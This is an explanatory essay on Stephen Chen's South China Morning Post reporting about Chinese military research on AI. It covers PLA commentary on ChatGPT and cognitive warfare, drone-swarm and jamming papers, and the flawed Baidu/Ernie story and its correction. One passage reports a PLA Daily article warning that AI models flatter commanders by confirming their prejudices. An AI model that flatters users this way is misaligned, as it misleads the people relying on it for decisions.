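# Stephen Chen's reporting on how Chinese military researchers see American AI and ChatGPT

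## Who is Stephen Chen, and what are his stories made from?

Stephen Chen is the science news editor of the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, where he has worked since 2006. He writes about research in China, much of it on weapons. He usually bases a story on a paper by scientists or engineers who work for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, or for the state companies and institutes that supply it. Some of these papers discuss how the PLA might use artificial intelligence and what the United States might do with it first. The papers are in Chinese and hard to get hold of, so most foreign readers who know of them do so through the SCMP.

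The newspaper says Chen produces exclusives, "some highly controversial or shrouded in secrecy". Chen's author feed at the SCMP (2026) lists fifty stories from late July 2025 to early April 2026. Judging by the headlines and opening lines, roughly two-thirds are about weapons or warfare, including a microwave weapon, a drone that fires an infantry rifle and a proposal to mine the waters around the Paracel Islands. The rest cover subjects such as gold deposits, thorium reactors and a railway in Laos. Five headlines mention AI, three of them on military stories, and none of the fifty mentions ChatGPT. Military AI is one of several subjects in Chen's reporting on defence research, and he treats papers about it much as he treats papers about artillery barrels.

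Other SCMP reporters, such as Liu Zhen, also cover the PLA and AI, and three of the fifty stories carry a colleague's name beside Chen's. Other outlets sometimes republish SCMP stories without a byline, so readers can easily credit Chen with work that may not be his.

### Terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on a very large amount of text to produce new text. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, runs on such models, and the Chinese company Baidu has one called Ernie.

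"Intelligentised warfare" is the PLA's term for a form of war in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's army, calls "intelligentisation" the focus of China's military reforms in recent years. Cognitive warfare is the effort to influence what an enemy's leaders, soldiers or public believe and decide. LLMs matter to cognitive warfare because they write fluent text cheaply and in any quantity.

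Threat perception is what a state or its armed forces believe an adversary can and intends to do to them. Even a mistaken belief can decide what a military builds. Chinese military researchers, for example, currently fear that American AI will help US forces find and destroy China's nuclear missiles. Stanciuc (2026) reports this in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, which summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies.

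### From journal paper to headline

One story from 2025 shows the whole sequence. That August, the Chinese journal *Electronics Optics & Control* published a paper on hunting submarines with AI. Meng Hao, a senior engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, led the team. Meng is therefore a defence-industry researcher rather than a "PLA-affiliated" one, who would work at one of the armed forces' own universities or institutes.

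Chen brought the paper to English readers on 14 September in *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%*. He summarises how the system combines data from helicopter-dropped sonar buoys, underwater sensors and radar with measurements of the sea's temperature and salt content. It uses these to build a live picture of what is happening under water and work out where to look, whereas older methods follow a set search pattern. A submarine's chance of escape would fall to 5 per cent. Chen also adds strategic context, writing that the study "suggests" that the era of the invisible submarine, long a cornerstone of naval deterrence, may be ending. Without the paper, a reader can't tell from "suggests" whether Meng's team drew that conclusion or Chen drew it for them.

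Other outlets then picked up the story. Within a day, Aliyeva (2025), in *China doubts artificial intelligence use in submarines*, wrote on the Azerbaijani site Azernews that AI might reduce a crew's chances of survival "by up to 5%". The story had described a fall *to* 5 per cent, so this wording turns a near-certain kill into a slight extra risk. The defence trade site Army Recognition, in *China Claims Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough Threatening the Stealth of US Nuclear Submarines*, attributed the claim to "state-linked reports", which makes an engineers' paper sound rather like a government announcement.

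Germany's international broadcaster, DW, did better in *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025), which specified that the success rate of about 95 per cent came from computer simulations. DW also asked an outsider, Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College, who thought that AI could help submarine hunters but that a fully networked system looked optimistic for now. However, DW suggested that news of such studies serves as psychological warfare, but offered no evidence that Meng's institute had foreign readers in mind.

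People often take that last step, from a paper to a motive. In January 2024 Fox News picked up an SCMP story about a Chinese state laboratory that had simulated attacks on American warships. The Maxwell School's *McFate Speaks With Fox News About Secret Chinese Lab* (2024) quotes Sean McFate, an adjunct professor there, as saying the Chinese had possibly done it "to simply freak out the American people and the U.S. Navy". A Chinese-language research paper is an odd way to do that, since someone has to translate it before it can frighten the US Navy.

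Most of Chen's other AI stories also start from a research paper. In *Chinese AI plays war games like a human*, Chen reported on a Chinese-language paper whose authors said that experienced military strategists had played with and against their program, AlphaWar, without recognising it as a machine. *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* drew on a paper by Jia Chenxing and colleagues at a college of the PLA's National Defence University. One exception is *China’s plan to use artificial intelligence to boost the thinking skills*, an older story about the commanders of nuclear submarines, which opens with what a senior scientist in the programme told the newspaper. Some of the paper-based stories cite unnamed people too. In Chen's September 2025 story about a naval defence against drone swarms, "some experts" compared it to a digital-age Great Wall.

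Chen also sometimes opens with the context, which sets the mood. He began a story about a Chinese "kill web" with Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. A kill web is a network of sensors, command systems and weapons that can still find and strike targets after losing some of its parts. He began a story about jamming Elon Musk's Starlink satellites with Ukraine's appeal to Musk in 2022.

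An SCMP story of May 2026 on electronic warfare shows how far the context in a story can diverge from the paper it reports. A Malaysian newspaper, The Star, republished it without a byline as *‘New form of war’* (2026). The story is based on a paper by Li Fukai, a senior engineer at a defence electronics institute, and his colleagues. Much of it is attributed to them, including the claim that AI can work out hours ahead which frequencies will best carry a long-range transmission. But some paragraphs near the top have no such attribution. These recount American losses to Iranian air defences and raise the question of how US technology would fare against China's if it struggles against Iran. The researchers' quoted remarks on the United States are much drier. They say American warships and early-warning aircraft carry devices that monitor radio-wave conditions in real time and routinely collect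 data on the upper atmosphere over key seas. No outside expert comments on any of it. The remark about monitoring devices is therefore a better guide than the Iran paragraphs to what Li's team thinks of the US military.

### Why few readers check the original

To do that sort of sifting properly, a reader needs the paper itself. Most Chinese journal papers are in China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a subscription database. According to *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post*, an essay in the China newsletter Pekingnology, a reader needs access to CNKI and has to search it with Chinese keywords. The essay also lists as an obstacle that the SCMP does not link to outside sources in its online articles, and its author doubts that many people look for the papers.

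The search is difficult because the English story may not include the details needed to search the database. "Meng Hao" in Roman letters could stand for several different names in Chinese characters. Journal titles can also be wrong. Chen's article on the AI commander gives the source as "*Common Control & Simulation*", which looks like a mistake for *Command Control & Simulation*, the journal that published Li's paper.

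Anyone who has the paper behind a story can quickly do a first check, even without reading Chinese. Pekingnology's author obtained the papers behind nine SCMP science stories, posted them online, and found that most had an official English title and abstract. In the essay, the author accuses the newspaper of exaggerating early-stage work. The author had earlier rebutted an SCMP report on Baidu and the PLA, and the newspaper then corrected it.

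### Policy, commentary and research papers

A headline that begins with "China's military" or "PLA scientists" may be based on any of several kinds of Chinese text, which differ greatly in authority.

Official policy comes from the Communist Party's leadership and the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA. They issue it through orders, regulations, government statements and major speeches, such as Xi Jinping's report to the Party congress in October 2022. The institution is committed to the positions in these texts. For example, Beijing has repeatedly said that AI should not replace humans in battlefield decisions.

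The *PLA Daily* stands a step below. It is the Commission's newspaper, and the archive publisher East View, in *Jiefangjun Bao (PLA Daily) Digital Archive*, calls it "a principal authoritative voice" of the PLA. Its editors work inside the military's political department, with no independent board above them. Publication there therefore means that the political department was content to see an article in print, which is some way short of a decision. According to *People's Liberation Army Daily* (2026), a profile by State Media Monitor, a project that tracks state-run media, the paper ran more than 2,600 editorials, commentaries and theoretical articles in 2025, or about seven a day, too many for all of them to be policy.

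A typical one appeared in June 2026. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reported a *PLA Daily* article on AI models' habit of telling users what they want to hear. According to the article, a commander who relies on such a model will have his prejudices confirmed and overlook alternatives, making miscalculation more likely. The article shows that this worry is respectable inside the PLA, but not that anyone has ordered a change. In *Deciphering PLA Media Commentaries on North Korea*, the research organisation RAND similarly concluded that isolated articles often lack authority, while a trend over years can reflect a shift in official thinking.

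Journal papers, Chen's main source, carry the least authority of the three. CNA, an American defence research organisation, devised a useful test of authority for PLA books, and the analyst Peter Mattis recommended it in an essay excerpted in Strategic Study India's *Observations on PLA Studies* (2015). Authoritative books tend to have principal editors and an editorial committee instead of individually named authors, and the relevant departments will have coordinated the text. The test works well enough for papers too, and a technical journal paper by a named engineer and some colleagues meets none of these criteria. Foreign analysts have long been tempted by such sources anyway. Erickson, in *Observations on PLA Studies*, quotes Mattis's complaint that retired officers and academics appear in more English-language reports than senior commanders do.

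Jia's AI commander shows that a paper can explore something Chinese policy forbids, so it would be a mistake to read this one as a statement of intent. The team gave its program supreme command over all branches of the PLA in large computer war games. Chen explained in the same story that the program stays in the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces and only the Central Military Commission may mobilise them.

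The researchers also disagree with one another, and some sound less confident than others. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) read 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers and researchers, defence engineers and academics. Its analysts found a widespread belief that AI offers China a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States. But many of the same experts feared that the PLA was still behind, and many had misgivings about the military using untrustworthy AI systems. Chen could have written an alarming or a reassuring story from these articles, depending on which one he chose.

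Some of these authors also have interests to promote. A contributor to the Brookings Institution's guide to what its experts read on China warns that Chinese reports, speeches and opinion pieces are often written in response to one another, and that interest groups use them to push their preferences, including support for particular military programmes. An engineer who writes that American AI is pulling ahead may well believe it, but he may also be seeking funding.

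## What did the stories say Chinese military researchers feared, and what did they propose?

Chen does not appear to have written about Chinese military researchers' fear of ChatGPT, and Chen's stories that treat American military AI as a danger to China are hard to find. Most of Chen's AI stories describe something Chinese researchers have designed or tested, so readers have to infer the researchers' fears from the problem they were trying to solve. Another SCMP reporter covered the PLA's debate about ChatGPT. The researchers stated their fears most plainly in the military press.

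### ChatGPT in the military press

Mao Weihao, a lecturer at the Army Command College in Nanjing, published an article about ChatGPT in the *PLA Daily* on 13 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released it. Zhang Tong's SCMP story about the article, *China's military kicks off debate on use of ChatGPT*, led with the uses Mao saw for the PLA. Mao thought the software could help find valuable information in the mass of data on the internet in peacetime, and write comprehensive battlefield reports in war, which would make planning more efficient. He also thought it could help plan cognitive warfare.

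Mao sounds more worried in translation. In *The PLA on Generative AI + NYC Meetup!*, Irene Zhang (2023) translated parts of the article and of several others from PLA publications for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Mao argued that highly digitalised countries are more open to cognitive attack because information, opinions and emotions spread faster there. Mao wrote that a model as good with language as ChatGPT could quickly assess the public mood, pick out useful information and write false statements to provoke people. Subtler use could damage a government's image, divide society and even overthrow the government. Mao called this "subduing the enemy without fighting", a phrase from Sun Tzu's *The Art of War*.

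Mao does not name the attacker in this passage, but Irene Zhang thinks he clearly implies that the United States will use its lead in language models this way. His next point supports her reading. He writes that the US military is reportedly concentrating on the same language technology in Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and forces of all its services. His evidence is thin. He cites a 2020 RAND report on how AI could serve the plan, for example by extracting intelligence from speech and text and passing it to squad commanders. That would help American soldiers on a battlefield, but it is very different from overthrowing a government.

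Chen Dongheng and Xu Yan, two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, had been more direct. They discussed ChatGPT by name in the same newspaper on 4 April, nine days before Mao's article, although Zhang Tong described his article as the first time China's armed forces had publicly discussed the technology. Their argument starts with the developers' choice of training text. They said Chinese made up only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's training text, so they considered its cultural leanings obvious.

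They then described how such a product could change what people think, as they believed the West had already done with cheap or free internet products. People stop questioning a convenient product they use every day, and information that looks objective can carry a slant. A chatbot that offers company and amusement can narrow its users' thinking, and one that supplies "standard answers" can spread American values along with them. They wrote that the early American lead in generative AI gave the United States "a new tool for information penetration". An American company could do the damage with a popular product, without a military operation. Both authors worked at the academy's institute for political work, which may explain why they worried more about beliefs than about targeting.

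Wang Wenbo, a columnist for the PLA's social media brand Jun Zhengping Studio, was more worried about falling behind. On 14 April Wang warned that once a "generation gap" in technology opens between countries, the one behind will be beaten. His example was 1937, when Japanese troops advanced to the Lugou Bridge outside Beijing and China suffered for having missed the age of engines. Wang also accused the CIA of planning to use generative AI against other countries. To show the danger of deepfakes, he wrote that Reuters had "released" thirty of them during the India–Pakistan crisis of 2019. Irene Zhang points out that Reuters had identified and reported on the videos, and suspects that Wang changed the verb on purpose.

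### What the military writers proposed

Some of the proposals were defensive. Chen Dongheng and Xu wanted China to protect its data, stay wary of chatbots that seem friendly, and build strong products of its own. *ChatGPT as a security threat*, a peer-reviewed article from 2025, says that Chinese anxiety about the chatbot extended to the security of the regime, and that the government then introduced measures to control generative AI. These included a requirement that chatbots' output support "socialist core values". The Washington Times (2023) quoted a report that said this could also harm the PLA, because a model that must agree with the Party may give its users bad information.

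Other PLA writers wanted to attack. In the *PLA Daily* on 9 May 2023, Wang Ligong and He Bing recommended releasing information before the enemy does, mixing truth with falsehood, and presenting one's own views through other people. They also proposed profiling individual opponents using data about their interests, habits and relationships, grouping similar people together, and sending them material designed to change their attitude to a war.

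Seven weeks earlier, Huang Yanlong and two colleagues at the National University of Defence Technology had described almost the same method in the same newspaper, and had attributed parts of it to "foreign militaries". An attacker gathers people's financial and communications data, sorts them into groups, sends each group tailored information through search engines and social media, then watches how they behave and adjusts the information. Irene Zhang notes that Huang's team left it unclear whether the PLA hoped to use these techniques or expected to face them. Wang and He's article suggests that at least some officers both hoped to use them and expected to face them. A PLA author who describes what foreigners do may therefore also be describing what he would like the PLA to do.

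Some researchers distrusted the tool whoever owned it. The Washington Times quoted two who wrote in April 2023 that no one could guarantee ChatGPT would not harm its users. They called it "still a black-box model", meaning that nobody can see how it reaches an answer. Chinese officials also feared that adversaries would penetrate the PLA's own AI systems and turn them against it. Josh Baughman, an analyst at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, concluded that China still saw a need to be "a first mover (or close follower)", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*.

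The debate soon moved past ChatGPT. In January 2025 the *PLA Daily* published Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual work. In April 2026 Liu reported in the SCMP on a commentary in the military press that listed more countermeasures. The PLA could use AI to detect hacking, jam and resist jamming, and find and quickly block disinformation. It could also develop "anti-AI" strategies to disrupt an opponent's "intelligent kill chains", the AI-assisted steps between finding a target and hitting it. Of the SCMP stories on this subject, Liu's comes closest to describing a plan against an enemy's military AI.

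### Drone swarms

The clearest example of a danger and a response in Chen's own stories is the naval "Great Wall", which he reported on 19 September 2025. Chen wrote that Chinese naval researchers wanted to protect warships from "saturation attacks" by up to thousands of cheap drones, too many for a ship to shoot down. The researchers called this an existential threat and thought that easily available commercial technology made it worse.

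The Indian broadcaster Zee News, retelling the story, identified the researchers as Professor Guo Chuanfu and his team at the Dalian Naval Academy, who wrote in the journal *Command Control and Simulation*. They imagined an enemy sending large numbers of AI-equipped drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. According to The Defense Post's *China Plans 'Great Wall' Anti-Drone Defense for Warships*, they feared that such drones, perhaps assembled from shop-bought parts, could overwhelm traditional naval defences.

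The team proposed a layered "counter-swarm system". Satellites and AI-powered sensors would find the drones, and hypersonic missiles, lasers and microwave weapons would destroy them. The mixture makes sense because a navy that fires an expensive missile at every cheap drone will run out of missiles before its enemy runs out of drones, whereas a laser can keep firing as long as it has power.

Both sides use AI in this fight, but Guo's team seems to have worried mainly about price and numbers. An enemy would not need America's best AI models to build such a swarm, and that enemy might not be America.

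Chinese researchers were still working on the problem of cheap drone swarms a year later. The Star's *Chinese coastguard proposes turning South China Sea isles into robotic fortress* (2026) describes a plan, partly from the China Coast Guard Academy, to defend disputed islands against them with coordinated machines instead of soldiers. The story has no confirmed byline, so it can't be counted as Chen's.

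### Jamming

The other danger that recurs in Chen's stories is losing radio and radar to enemy jamming. One example is his May 2026 story on electronic warfare, which the SCMP published under his name and The Star ran without a byline. It was based on a paper that Li Fukai's team had published on 29 April in *Command Control and Simulation*, the same journal that published Guo's.

Li said that American ships and aircraft monitor the upper atmosphere, and Li's team wrote that these measurements support navigation and communications. Long-range radio can travel beyond the horizon by bouncing off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer high above the Earth that changes from hour to hour. A navy that measures the layer constantly knows which frequencies will get through. The advantage that Li's team credited to the United States was good data, and the team did not mention American AI in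 the remarks that Chen quoted.

The researchers proposed using the AI frequency forecast, which would draw on ground and space sensors. With it, the PLA could set up a link over more than 5,000 kilometres without a satellite and maintain it during a solar storm or an electronic attack. To counter jamming, they described signals designed to confuse the jammer. In experiments at the National University of Defence Technology, these signals cut the error rate under strong jamming from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 and raised the amount of data sent by nearly 300 per cent.

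Another system steers an antenna's beam towards friendly receivers within microseconds. The field result given for it, however, comes from a phone network rather than a battlefield. Data rates rose by over 25 per cent for 5G users at the edge of coverage. Li's team called their examples "application scenario case studies", which suggests they were surveying a field more than announcing a weapon. When Desmarais (2026) repeated the story for Euronews, experts told the broadcaster that the extent of China's military AI remained unclear.

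An earlier story, from 6 September 2025, was about an AI-assisted radar on a Chinese military aircraft. Chen reported that under heavy jamming an ordinary radar lost its target for about a quarter of the engagement, while the AI-assisted one tracked it almost perfectly. The headline described a radar that "cannot be jammed", which is a strong claim to base on a flight test on an unidentified aircraft. Chen himself wrote that the developers had disclosed only limited data about it.

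### Submarines and the kill web

The AI submarine hunter that Meng Hao's team described is meant to counter enemy submarines, whatever AI they carry. The newspaper illustrated Chen's story with an American submarine, which suggests to readers that the enemy is the United States. China's own submarines lack direct access to deep water, DW explained, which makes them less credible as a means of nuclear retaliation. A system that finds submarines anywhere would therefore also threaten the Chinese navy if the United States built one.

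The famous 5 per cent is harder to pin down than the headline suggests. Chen wrote that one submarine in twenty would escape "detection and attack". The German technology site heise, in *Only 5 percent chance of escape*, reported that the AI found and tracked the submarine in about 95 per cent of simulations, and that a submarine's chance of survival fell to 5 per cent once the AI had located it. These cannot both be right. If the AI misses 5 per cent of submarines, and 5 per cent of those it finds survive anyway, then nearly 10 per cent survive in all:

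0.05 + (0.95 × 0.05) = 0.0975

More likely, the only original figure was a 95 per cent detection rate, and the 5 per cent is the remainder. If so, it is the share of submarines that the AI failed to find in a simulation, and the submarines it did find would still have to be hit.

The system also includes a chatbot-like part. According to heise, voice assistants would suggest to the crew in plain language how to engage the target, to reduce their mental load in combat. Meng's team next wanted to add more data from surface ships and drones.

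Chen is even less direct about the danger in his kill web story of 26 September 2025. He wrote that China appeared to be building something like Skynet, the network in the *Terminator* films. The obvious reason for a military to want such a network is that it expects an enemy to hit its headquarters and communications early in a war. However, the fear in the headline, that the kill web might "evolve to a Skynet", concerns China's own system, and the comparison with the films is no evidence that the engineers share it.

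### The caged commander

The June 2024 *AI commander* story takes that fear of one's own machine seriously. Jia Chenxing's team made the program imitate a human commander's experience, habits of thought and personality, including the flaws. They wrote that military AI held potential and risk, and presented their project as a "viable" way to deal with the difficulty. Their countermeasure was the laboratory itself, at the Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang.

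Chen explained the restriction with a principle the Chinese military must strictly follow, "The Party commands the gun". An AI that gave orders to the army would take that command away from the Party, however well it fought. Chen also reported that drones and robotic dogs at the front were getting more freedom to move and fire, so the restriction applies to command more than to lethal force. But Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks the *PLA Daily* may no longer be able to keep its promise that AI will not replace commanders.

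None of these fears or proposals concerned ChatGPT. *China's military lab AI connects to commercial large language models*, an SCMP story from January 2024, describes a Chinese military laboratory using ChatGPT-like systems. However, the laboratory used them to teach the military's AI about human enemies, and nobody in the story expressed fear of an American chatbot.

### Counting the headlines

Chen's feed gives a rough measure of how seldom the stories present AI as a danger to China. Of its fifty headlines, the five that mention AI sort as follows:

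| | Danger to China | Chinese advance or plan |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 0 | 3 (radar, submarine hunter, kill web) |
| Civilian | 0 | 2 (national "AI+" plan, railway tunnel) |

The story about the naval "Great Wall" comes closest to being an exception. Its headline is about a danger, but the danger is a swarm of drones, and AI appears only in the summary below the headline. Counting it would make the tally one to five. This story and the three military stories in the table all appeared between 6 and 26 September 2025. No headline in the following six months mentions military AI.

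The sample is only fifty headlines, some perhaps written by editors, and it misses 2023, when the debate about ChatGPT was liveliest. But a lack of fear among the researchers probably doesn't explain the headlines' lopsidedness, given the more than 100 Chinese studies behind the New York Times review that Stanciuc summarised. A new radar makes a better science story than an engineer's worry about someone else's radar. A reader who knew these researchers only from Chen's headlines would think them far more confident than they are.

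## How closely do the stories follow the papers they report?

The best-documented comparison between an SCMP story on military AI and its source paper concerns Baidu. On 12 January 2024 the newspaper reported that a PLA laboratory had connected its own AI to two Chinese commercial chatbots, Baidu's Ernie and iFlyTek's Spark. The story's byline is unconfirmed, so its mistakes are evidence of how the SCMP handles such papers, not of how Chen in particular does.

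### The agent that nobody had built

Sun Yifeng and colleagues at the PLA's Information Engineering University had published the paper a month earlier in *Command Control & Simulation*. It addresses a common problem in headquarters, where staff receive a great deal of information about a battle and struggle to tell where it is heading. They proposed a "situation awareness agent", a program that would use the current state of the battlefield to work out several ways the fighting might develop, leaving the final decision to a human.

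The agent would have parts for memory, planning, execution and evaluation. An LLM could serve as the long-term memory, because it already holds a lot of knowledge that a suitable prompt can draw out. Before a battle, the evaluation part would run simulations to test the plans and adjust the contents of the memory. After the battle, the agent would revise its memory again based on what had happened. The researchers called this "a preliminary idea and attempt".

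To test the idea, the researchers used ordinary chatbots as the memory. Instead of using a planner, they treated the chatbot's last answer as the enemy's next move. The whole test consisted of three prompts and three answers. Within days of the story, Zichen Wang, founder of the newsletter Pekingnology, translated them in its article *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*.

The first prompt gave Ernie lists of Libyan missile brigades and American aircraft, and some targets, including Muammar Gaddafi's headquarters. Ernie had to plan the American attack, including the route of the reconnaissance aircraft. The prompt already divided the attack into two phases, with air defences first and the main targets second. In the part of the answer that Wang translated, Ernie divided the aircraft between tasks and noted that each F-111F bomber had a crew of two, but gave no route.

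The second prompt asked how Libya should respond. Ernie suggested moving air-defence missiles to likely targets such as Tripoli and Benghazi, attacking the American carriers, jamming, resisting any landing, and cooperating with countries such as Russia. Sun's team found this too general to help a commander prepare for the different ways a battle might go.

In the third prompt, the researchers gave Spark a map of the 1991 Gulf War and asked where six American and Arab formations would go next. Spark predicted that four would head towards Hafar al-Batin, a Saudi city behind the coalition's own lines, so most of the attacking army would have been marching away from the Iraqis. The researchers were pleased that the map had made the predictions more specific.

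The South China Morning Post gave a very different account:

| The SCMP story | The paper by Sun's team |
|---|---|
| A military AI turns data from sensors and frontline units into text or images and sends them to commercial models | A design for an agent, with no working version |
| The process needs no human involvement | "Fully automatic" describes the goal |
| The test simulated a US invasion of Libya in 2011 | The aircraft and targets are those of 1986 |
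| The models "successfully predicted" the next American move | Ernie could assign tasks to aircraft, but only in general terms |
| The military AI drew a detailed map for Spark | The map came from a "classic battle case" |

The SCMP's claim that "the entire process is completely free of human involvement" comes from one Chinese word, *quanzidong*, which means "fully automatic". Sun's team used it to explain what they meant by intelligent deduction, in which a machine uses its knowledge of war, as a human would, to work out fully automatically how a battle will end. The SCMP understood the word well enough but wrongly applied it to the exchanges with the chatbots. Wang calls the newspaper's version a mistranslation and prefers "of its own volition", which is a stranger translation.

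The researchers made that mistake easy to make by calling their three exchanges "experiments" and writing in one place that the agent describes the battlefield in natural language, as if the agent were already running. In the next paragraph, they wrote that the prompt was built from known information about both armies. Wang's translation adds a "we" that isn't in the Chinese sentence, but he is surely right that the researchers wrote the prompts themselves. He also found published copies of the map that the military AI had supposedly drawn.

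The wrong date is harder to excuse, because the US Air Force had retired the F-111F well before 2011 and Ernie's answer also included the aircraft carrier *Coral Sea*, which left service in 1990. Wang's colleague Yuxuan Jia, who wrote part of the rebuttal, got the year right but named Operation Prairie Fire, a naval clash in March 1986. The F-111s attacked Gaddafi's compound in an air raid that April.

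The date matters because a chatbot trained on history may remember what the Americans did rather than predict it. Jia raises this objection to the paper itself, and the prompt had also revealed the two phases. For both reasons, the test cannot show whether Ernie can predict anything.

The SCMP did report that the work was preliminary, that Ernie's forecasts could be vague, and that Sun's team had given no details of the link between the two systems. There was no link to describe, and the missing details should have worried an editor.

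The story ends with a warning that without care "the scenario depicted in the Terminator movies may really come true". It came from a computer scientist in Beijing who asked the newspaper not to name him, and who feared giving LLMs unrestricted access to military networks. Sun's team did not say it, so it is no evidence of what PLA researchers fear. (Chen has used the *Terminator* films too, but so have a great many journalists, and this doesn't identify the author.)

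### The fall in Baidu's shares and the correction

The first version of the story said the laboratory had "forged a physical link" between its AI system and the two chatbots, which implied that the companies had cooperated with the PLA. Baidu replied on Saturday that it had no partnership with the university and did not know of the project, and that any model the researchers used would have been the public version.

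Baidu's shares still fell 11.5 per cent in Hong Kong on Monday 15 January, their biggest drop since 2022, cutting the company's value by about HK$36 billion (US$4.6 billion). Investors worried that Washington might impose sanctions on Chinese firms to stop them working with the PLA, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). That evening Baidu issued a fuller denial, saying it had provided no tailored service to the authors or their institutions.

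The SCMP changed "forged a physical link" to "tested", at first without telling readers. *Baidu sinks most since 2022 despite denying links to PLA AI*, OODA Loop's summary of a news report on the fall in Baidu's shares, noted that the newspaper had removed the phrase "without explanation". The SCMP later added a correction note.

Wang's two essays give different times for the note. The 2024 rebuttal puts it at 6:04 pm on Monday, after the day's trading. His review of SCMP science stories, published in 2025, puts it on Tuesday afternoon, some hours after his rebuttal. Monday is right, because Goldstein (2024), in *Baidu denies Chinese military link after report sent stock tumbling*, reported the correction at 7:32 am New York time that day, 8:32 pm in Hong Kong. The rebuttal can't have prompted the note, since it mentions the note. Baidu's complaints or the fall in its shares are more likely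 causes.

The correction was also incomplete. The new wording, that the laboratory "tested its AI system on" Ernie, still implies that the laboratory has an AI system. The headline still says the laboratory's AI "connects" to commercial models, while the line below it now says there is "no direct link between the two".

Baidu's shares did not recover after the correction. They rose by as much as 4.3 per cent on Tuesday, after analysts called the selling excessive, but by Wednesday they stood at HK$96.8. Verdict put the total fall since the story at 14.7 per cent, though not all of that can be blamed on the story, because the rest of the market was falling too.

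Other writers kept repeating the claims. *China’s New AI Model Predicts Movements on the Battlefield*, published by the Israeli security site iHLS, said the process was automated and needed no human involvement. It relied on the technology site Interesting Engineering, which had relied on the SCMP's report on Sun's three prompts. Six months after the correction, *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024), an academic survey, cited the Interesting Engineering article for the claim that China uses Ernie to predict behaviour on the battlefield.

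### Nine more stories

Wang's 2025 review in Pekingnology covers nine SCMP science stories from the preceding year, on subjects from encryption to water cannon. Wang once worked for Xinhua, China's state news agency, and later joined the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing. He objects that such stories make Chinese science look like a threat, so a reader may suspect him of protecting his country's image, though he says nobody asked or paid him to write the review. His background matters less than it might because anyone can check his case against the papers he posted.

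He does not name any reporters, saying only that most of the stories carry the bylines of "a tiny group". The review therefore does not establish that Chen wrote any of the nine.

Several stories presented early designs as finished machines. In March 2025 the SCMP reported on a deep-sea cable cutter that "could reset the world order" and could work 4,000 metres down. The engineers had tested it in a water tank, and it weighed about 5 kilograms under water. In April 2024 the SCMP reported that researchers had installed an Nvidia chip in an aircraft that could fly at more than seven times the speed of sound. The researchers had actually run a simplified model of an engine on the chip. They warned that applying it to a real vehicle would take more research. The SCMP included this warning in the story's seventeenth paragraph.

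Others added a military target that the researchers had not mentioned. By Wang's count, a story about a radar network names the American F-22 stealth fighter 21 times and the paper never does. Wang also could not find the headline's claim that the method increased the F-22's radar signature 60,000 times. It looks like the newspaper's own arithmetic. The story gives the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how big it looks on radar, as 1 square centimetre, and says the new method makes it look like an aircraft of just over 6 square metres:

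6 m² ÷ 0.0001 m² = 60,000

The smaller number is an estimate for an aircraft that the researchers did not name, and they ran their tests on a computer.

The SCMP also linked stealth fighters to an experiment in which a receiver detected a small commercial drone by the way it blocked and scattered signals from a Starlink satellite. In the researchers' simulation, with the drone flying at 100 metres, the method worked up to a horizontal distance of 77 metres, which is far from showing that it could find an F-22.

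In the strangest case, the SCMP asked whether a "monster whirlpool" had caught the USS *Connecticut*, an American submarine that hit an unknown object in the South China Sea on 2 October 2021. Chinese scientists had tracked the whirlpool from 15 to 21 September. The SCMP said that the government had "declassified" their work, but the scientists had announced the study in 2018 and released data from it months before the story.

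Wang's third complaint is that each story relies on one paper and seldom quotes an outside expert. The SCMP called the cable-cutter paper peer-reviewed. The journal that published it, *Mechanical Engineer*, promises authors a decision within five working days and charges them to publish, so the review may not have been very thorough. The newspaper did seek some comment for other stories, but Nvidia declined to comment on the engine model, and the whirlpool scientists declined to discuss the submarine.

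Some of the exaggeration started with the researchers. The SCMP claimed that China was using an ancient silk-weaving technique to solve problems with the F-22's stealth coating. The source was a four-page paper in a knitting journal, whose lead author was a master's student at a textile school. But the researchers had written that their fabric met the requirements for "high-performance absorbing materials in the stealth field". The phrase "real and substantial threat" in a story about quantum computers and encryption also came from the researchers, although they admitted in their abstract that the method only matched traditional mathematics.

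Wang sometimes overstates his case. He writes that the Starlink researchers were aiming at something completely different from stealth aircraft, but their abstract lists "anti-stealth" as one of the technique's advantages. He also chose his nine stories to show a pattern, so nobody can use them to estimate how often the SCMP gets a paper wrong.

Neither Chen nor the SCMP appears to have answered the review in public. The newspaper had already corrected one of the nine, a story that credited Huawei with a data-encoding method used in a submarine communication test. It rewrote the headline and opening, and explained that Huawei was not the technology's only owner.

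### What can be said for the reporting

The SCMP's story was flawed, but foreign specialists learned from it that Sun's paper existed. Hardly anyone outside China would have heard of the paper otherwise. After the story appeared, an online link to the paper returned an error message for users in Hong Kong and Taiwan but still worked in mainland China, according to OODA Loop.

*The Humble Brag*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, begins with a January 2025 SCMP story about a Chinese war game in which American missiles sank a Chinese destroyer. It treats the sinking as unremarkable, since the missiles were designed to sink ships, but finds it a little more surprising that a peer-reviewed publication printed the result. The story's byline is unconfirmed, but the story shows that the newspaper reports on papers in which China loses.

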